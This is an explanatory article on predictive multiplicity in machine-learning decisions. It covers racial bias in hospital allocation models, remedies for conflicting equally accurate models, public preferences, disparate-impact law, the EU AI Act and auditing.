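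In their view, stable decisions are not arbitrary, and agreement among the acceptable models is "strong justification for the given decision". If the decision is stable for few of the selected patients, they suggest the organisation should think harder about its choice of model, or reconsider using one at all.

A patient whose rejection is stable can't blame the developer's choice among acceptable models, but the rejection may still be wrong because those models may all share the same bias. If a hospital considers only models that predict costs, for example, a sick Black patient with low recorded costs may be rejected under every one of them. Adding illness as a target might expose the mistake, because the patient's place would then depend on how the targets are weighted. It can't expose a bias that all the targets share, however, and recorded illness, like costs, depends on access to care,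 because a condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it.

In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same hospital data to train models to predict whether patients would have a given number of chronic illnesses. All the good models gave systematically lower predictions for Black patients than for equally sick white patients, even though race wasn't an input. Jain and colleagues suggest that the data may be too limited to capture barriers to care, especially if minority patients are under-represented.

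### Fair allocations that good models miss

Jain and colleagues look at allocations instead of models. Suppose ten people compete for five places, six of them are qualified, and a model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified people and four ways to choose one of the unqualified people, so 60 allocations are equally useful by this count. They ask how many of these allocations a search through good models would find.

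The researchers ran 250 simulations of 1,000 patients each for every combination of settings. One setting had 250 places and about 320 qualified patients, meaning those who would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. They produced good models in four ways: using different sets of features, resampling the training data, shuffling its order, and deliberately nudging a neural network's weights. Each method gave roughly 1,000 models or more, but many of these selected the same patients. Nudging the weights gave 999 models but only 54 distinct allocations.

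| Measure (250 places, about 320 qualified) | Good models | Equally useful allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest illness ratio, Black to white | 1.12–1.19 | 0.86 |
| Chance of the same outcome under two random allocations | 95–99% | 80% |
| Qualified patients never selected | 10–29% | 0% |

The illness ratio divides the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected white patients. A ratio above 1 means that the selected Black patients were sicker on average, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to be selected. None of the four methods found an allocation that removed this gap.

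For comparison with the last row, a single good model selected about 219 of the 320 qualified patients and turned away about 100. When the researchers varied the models by shuffling the training data, every model turned away the same 91 or so qualified patients, but that number was only about 33 when they varied the features. So if several hospitals used different good models, whether a rejected patient got another chance would depend on how the models differed.

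The allocation behind the 0.86 figure is hard to match because it uses information that nobody has until the year is over. It puts the sickest qualified patients first, but a hospital could only have predicted who would qualify and which illnesses they would have. Part of the gap therefore exists because hospitals can't know these outcomes in advance, and no way of choosing among models could close that part. Jain and colleagues accept that decision-makers lack this information, but argue that knowing about the missed allocations should lead them to collect more.

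The gap also depends on how scarce the places are. With 100 places, models with different features had ratios of 0.90 to 0.97, about the same as the reference allocations. With 500 places and 320 qualified patients, the reference allocation itself had a ratio of 1.21. A lower ratio isn't always fairer. The researchers point out that a hospital could lower it by choosing the least ill Black patients and the most ill white ones.

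Each simulation used a single target, so the study doesn't test index models. Watson-Daniels and colleagues' results suggest that mixing targets would change more places than switching between models of one target. It is still unknown whether mixing targets would reach the patients whom none of the good models selected.

The two groups also disagree about what makes a decision arbitrary. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the 2025 study, and Deborah Hellman had earlier argued that a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. Jain and colleagues adopt this definition, under which no model in the Rashomon set is arbitrary. They still think relying on one model can be unfair, because equally qualified people may have equal claims to a place. They therefore think the system treats a qualified patient worst when every good model rejects that patient, whereas Watson-Daniels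 and her co-authors consider a rejection well justified if it holds under every acceptable model.

### Keeping racial context in fairness research

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024), Watson-Daniels also examines how researchers handle race when they study algorithms. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and doesn't discuss multiplicity. She draws on Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's account of color-blind racism, an ideology that makes racial inequality look reasonable by explaining it in neutral terms. For instance, someone might say that neighbourhoods are segregated because people like to live near others like themselves, which leaves out the history of discriminatory housing policy. A person can reason this way without any racist intent.

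She offers researchers three guidelines. The first is to notice and challenge work that ignores racial context. The second is to give proper weight to the experience of minority groups, without assuming that every minority researcher is an expert on racism. The third is to attend to the continuing harm from past discrimination, even where there has been progress.

She warns above all that researchers lose context when they turn a social idea into a technical one. Black feminists and legal scholars developed intersectionality to describe how systems of oppression compound each other. In fairness research, she argues, it often just means combining categories such as race and gender. Researchers then ask whether they can compute results for so many subgroups, and they stop asking about oppression. She recommends that after each such translation, researchers check what was lost and restore it.

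She sees a similar loss of context when researchers concerned only with racism write about "bias" in general, though she accepts the broader word for broader work. Another of her examples is developers' choice to predict rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending. Police arrest people more heavily in some communities than in others, so a model trained on arrest records is likely to reproduce that pattern. She also expects debates about healthcare algorithms to shift from whether they discriminate against Black patients to whether considering race is unfair to white patients. Her examples show how context can disappear, but she doesn't measure how often it does, and she mainly discusses anti-Black racism in the United States.

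## What should developers, auditors and regulators do about model selection?

Watson-Daniels asks developers to measure how much equally good models conflict and to publish the results, with separate figures for different groups of people. She also wants the people who use a model to know which of its predictions conflict with those of equally good models. She writes in her thesis that these users could then decline to use such a prediction, pass the case to a human expert or rely on the model less. If few decisions hold under every acceptable model, she and her co-authors suggest reconsidering whether to use a model at all.

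Her requests are mostly for information, which would go first to the organisation using the model. A bank could learn that an equally good model would have approved a loan, refuse it anyway and never tell the applicant. A right to contest the refusal would require the bank to inform the applicant and give someone the power to change the decision. Marx and colleagues come closer to proposing such a right. Existing rules on explaining refusals mainly help applicants who can point to a mistake, such as a bankruptcy that never happened, but when good models conflict, every fact in the file may be correct.

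The thesis ends with a research agenda and proposes no legislation. Watson-Daniels calls for work on how to communicate multiplicity, drawing on data visualisation and the study of how people use computers. She also wants measures that encourage technical researchers to be more open, which she considers especially important now that language models are widely used.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

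A developer who finds conflicting models still has to decide what to do about them. In their 2026 tutorial, Ganesh and Watson-Daniels match each concern with a different remedy:

| Concern | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Good models give the same person different answers | Combine the models |
| Every decision-maker rejects the same people (outcome homogenization) | Choose at random among the models |
| Results differ between groups | Use a further criterion, such as group fairness, to choose a model |

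The simplest way to combine models is to average their predictions. In her thesis, Watson-Daniels tested this on the neural networks from her study of model updates, building several averaged models and checking how often they disagreed. On the census data, the share of people with conflicting predictions fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, and the share whose prediction changed after a large update fell from 5.8% to 0.2%. Performance stayed about the same. Averaging therefore makes predictions much more repeatable, but it adds no evidence about any individual. It also hides the conflict, which makes a decision harder to challenge, as Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*.

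Another way of combining models uses past outcomes to settle their disagreements. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tests one such procedure, invented by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein. It finds a group of people to whom one model gives clearly higher risks than the other, and compares both models' estimates with what happened to that group. Suppose one model puts the average risk of default for 200 borrowers at 30%, and another puts it at 50%. If 48% of them defaulted, the procedure raises the first model's estimates for those borrowers. It repeats this with other groups until few large disagreements remain. Each correction improves the corrected model's accuracy score, and on five datasets the pairs of models became almost identical. However, the procedure compares group averages, so it can't show which model was right about an individual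 borrower.

In the tutorial's hiring case, a company receives over 100 applications a week and wants a model to pick 25 for recruiters to read. It finds 100 equally good models that all meet the 80% rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The audience votes on whether the company should average the models' predictions, draw at random from everyone who makes the top 25 under any of the models, or use the model with the most equal selection rates by race and gender. The slides don't mark any answer as correct.

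This example uses invented numbers and covers only gender. Suppose 48 women and 72 men apply. All 100 models select the same 20 people, eight of them women. Sixty models give the last five places to group A, which contains one woman, and 40 give them to group B, which contains two. Group A also has the higher average scores. A model that picks group A selects 19% of the women and 22% of the men, which meets the 80% rule. A model that picks group B selects 21% of the women and 21% of the men.

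| Response | The 20 whom all models select | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the predictions | Selected | Selected | Rejected |
| Draw 25 of the 30 at random | 83% chance each | 83% chance each | 83% chance each |
| Use the model with the most equal rates | Selected | Rejected | Selected |

The random draw puts even the 20 unanimous choices at risk. The company could avoid this by guaranteeing them places and drawing only for the last five, which would give each member of groups A and B a 50% chance.

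In a second version of the case, the company sells its tool to many employers. If three employers with similar applicants all average the models' predictions, all three reject group B. If each employer instead uses one model drawn at random from the 30, all three reject a given member of group B only about once in 216 times. But the other 90 applicants have no chance under either method, because no model selects them. Jain and colleagues found the same limit with patients whom every good model rejected.

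In the tutorial's loan case, all the models reject an applicant but disagree about what that person should change to qualify, so the applicant may still lack reliable advice. The bank could give the advice that is easiest to follow, the most varied options, or the advice that works under most of the models. The last is probably the safest for an applicant who will reapply after the bank has updated its model.

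### Is an arbitrary decision wrong?

Creel and Hellman argue that a person has no complaint just because a decision was arbitrary. They define a lender's method as arbitrary if it serves the lender's own aims badly. This would wrong a rejected borrower only if the lender owed it to borrowers to pursue its own profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. An employer who announces criteria and then ignores them may wrong applicants by breaking a commitment, and one who rejects people because of their race wrongs them by discriminating, but the arbitrariness is not what wrongs them.

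Creel and Hellman think arbitrary decisions become more serious when many employers use the same tool. An applicant rejected by one eccentric employer can apply elsewhere, but a flawed tool that many employers share can shut them out of much of the job market. Exclusion on this scale does serious harm, so it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one. Breaking up a dominant supplier might not be enough, because competing firms often train their models on the same data and may repeat the same mistakes. Creel and Hellman therefore favour measures that make decisions less uniform, including some randomness.

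On this view, disagreement between lenders can protect applicants, so combining models could make things worse for them if it led every lender to the same decision. The danger depends on how similar the models are in practice, and Gorecki and Hardt's tests suggest that unanimous rejections are rare.

Some people can't go elsewhere for a decision. A defendant faces one court, and a patient may have access to only one hospital programme. Ganesh and Watson-Daniels say the choice of remedy should take this into account, along with whether the question has a factual answer, how much chance affects the outcome and whether the decision-maker is a public body. Black and colleagues' argument about justification also applies to a single lender, which has to explain why it used the model that led to a rejection.

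Much of Watson-Daniels's case for reporting holds even if arbitrariness isn't a wrong. A doctor needs to know whether an equally good model would give a different risk estimate, because the treatment may depend on it. That is a reason to disclose disagreement between models even if nobody has wronged the patient. The objection that arbitrariness isn't a wrong has more force against the claim that a rejected job applicant deserves a remedy merely because another good model would have selected them.

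### What lay people prefer

Meyer and colleagues asked members of the public about conflicting models. In a preliminary study, 199 people rated 18 possible uses of AI for how much was at stake and how uncertain the answer was. The researchers chose eight of these, including tumour detection, tax audits and airline upgrades, and recruited 358 adults in the United States for the main survey.

Participants learned what multiplicity is, then rated the fairness of one AI system. After learning that a second system agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first, they rated the first system again. Average fairness ratings didn't change significantly. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the system's decisions fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13.

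Participants then chose between pairs of methods for handling cases where the two systems disagreed. They picked a human expert 79.5% of the time it was on offer and a random choice 27.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Building a more complex model was fairly popular, but keeping the original system was not. Participants preferred a human more strongly when more was at stake. The researchers left out choosing the fairest model because people can define fairness in incompatible ways.

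These results support Watson-Daniels's suggestion of deferring to a person. They also suggest that random selection is unpopular, though not necessarily unfair. But the cases were hypothetical, and the researchers didn't tell participants that their own result depended on which system the organisation used. Participants may also have imagined a human expert who would listen to them and get the answer right. If models conflict on thousands of cases, human review could cancel out the savings from using a model. Meyer and colleagues suggest combining models first and sending only the remaining conflicts to a person.

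### A duty to look for a fairer model

American legal scholars have used multiplicity to argue for a stronger obligation on companies. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a practice that gives groups unequal access to housing, jobs or credit can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, by Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, describes the steps of a case. The plaintiff first shows that the company's system produces unequal results. The company can reply that the system is a business necessity, for example because no other model is as accurate. The plaintiff can still win by finding an alternative that meets the company's needs with less disparity.

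In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should have to look for a less discriminatory algorithm, and use it, before they deploy a system with unequal effects. If many models are equally accurate, accuracy alone can't show that a particular disparity was necessary. Companies have the resources and are better placed to search than a rejected applicant. Watson-Daniels's thesis mentions that the choice of a model may come under scrutiny if a fairer one was available, but the legal duty is Black and her colleagues' proposal.

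Solon Barocas, one of the scholars behind the proposal, examined its limits with Benjamin Laufer and Manish Raghavan in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). According to Dai and colleagues' summary, they showed that there are limits to how fair an equally accurate model can be, and that finding the fairest one can be computationally intractable. A model that reduces disparity in the data used for the search may not reduce it for new applicants.

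Dai and colleagues are more hopeful. They found that searching for a fair model produces much less disparity than picking a good model at random, and they give efficient search methods that work under certain conditions. But they count any way of assigning yes or no to the people in a dataset as a model. For ten people, that makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models, many of which no ordinary training method would produce. A company choosing among models it could train may therefore gain less.

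They also show that, in large datasets, the typical model in the Rashomon set is about as inaccurate as the tolerance allows, because there are far more ways to make many mistakes than to make a few. Suppose a model's predictions may differ from those of the most accurate model on up to five of 100 cases, and each difference lowers accuracy by the same amount. About 95% of the possible models differ on exactly five. A company that raises the tolerance will have far more models to search, but should expect most of them to be about as inaccurate as the new limit allows.

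Courts and regulators also have to decide whether an alternative model is fairer or only looks fairer in a limited sample. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for this. An alternative counts if its expected results are at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. The test assumes that no such alternative exists unless the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. This favours the company when data are scarce. A duty to search for alternatives would place more of the burden on the company.

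Enforcement has weakened in the United States, where Executive Order 14281 directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. But in 2025, Dai and colleagues argued that the written law had not changed and that companies could still be liable.

### Conflicting cases under the European AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and education, to be appropriately accurate. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue that an overall accuracy score isn't enough. They point out that a provider's technical documentation must cover "degrees of accuracy for specific persons", and that the instructions for organisations using the system must include similar information where appropriate.

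In their reading, a provider can meet these requirements by showing how far good models conflict over each person. They measure this with a conflict ratio, which is the share of models on the losing side:

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of good models that predict yes for person x, and n₀ is the number that predict no. In the hiring example, everyone in groups A and B has a ratio of 0.4, while the 20 unanimous choices have a ratio of 0. The highest possible value is 0.5. Unlike ambiguity, this ratio distinguishes one dissenting model from an even split. An organisation could use it to send only the most disputed cases to a human reviewer, which is more practical when almost everyone's prediction is ambiguous.

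Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers supply a tool for calculating the ratio for every new case. Organisations using the system would then bring in human oversight where conflict is high, or reconsider using the system. Watson-Daniels asks for something similar, but Frohnapfel and colleagues present it as a way to comply with a law.

The tool may not need many models. On the COMPAS data, an exhaustive search found over two million good decision trees, which gave conflicting predictions for 52% of people. Just 500 models, trained by varying the settings and resampling the data, gave conflicting predictions for 44%. But in some of the other experiments, the researchers counted models as good even if they were ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. A provider with a stricter cutoff would probably flag fewer people.

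The legal argument is less certain than the method. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that accuracy figures for each group are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify how to choose the individuals to assess. The European standards that should settle which measures count were unfinished in February 2026, and the researchers expected them in the second half of the year.

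### What auditors need to see

An outside auditor can't infer how a system behaves from its training data or the developer's instructions, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that auditors need access to the finished model. At a minimum, they should have black-box access, meaning they can feed the model cases of their choice and see the results. This lets them see how the deployed system treats people without exposing its code or training data.

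An auditor can't tell from the finished model why the developers built it that way. Intent often matters in American law, and some problems are easier to spot in the design. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, which once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own researchers found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights earlier might have made the company justify them. Cen and Alur still think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, and warn that very broad access could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses.

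Existing audits can miss multiplicity altogether. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, which must compare selection rates by sex and race or ethnicity. The audit doesn't have to check whether an equally good tool would have chosen different applicants. An auditor with black-box access to only one model can't check this, because it requires other models for comparison. If developers kept a small set of alternatives, as Frohnapfel and colleagues propose, an auditor could query them all and count conflicting decisions without seeing the training data. The auditor would still need to know how the developer chose the set, since a developer could hide conflict by keeping only models that agree.
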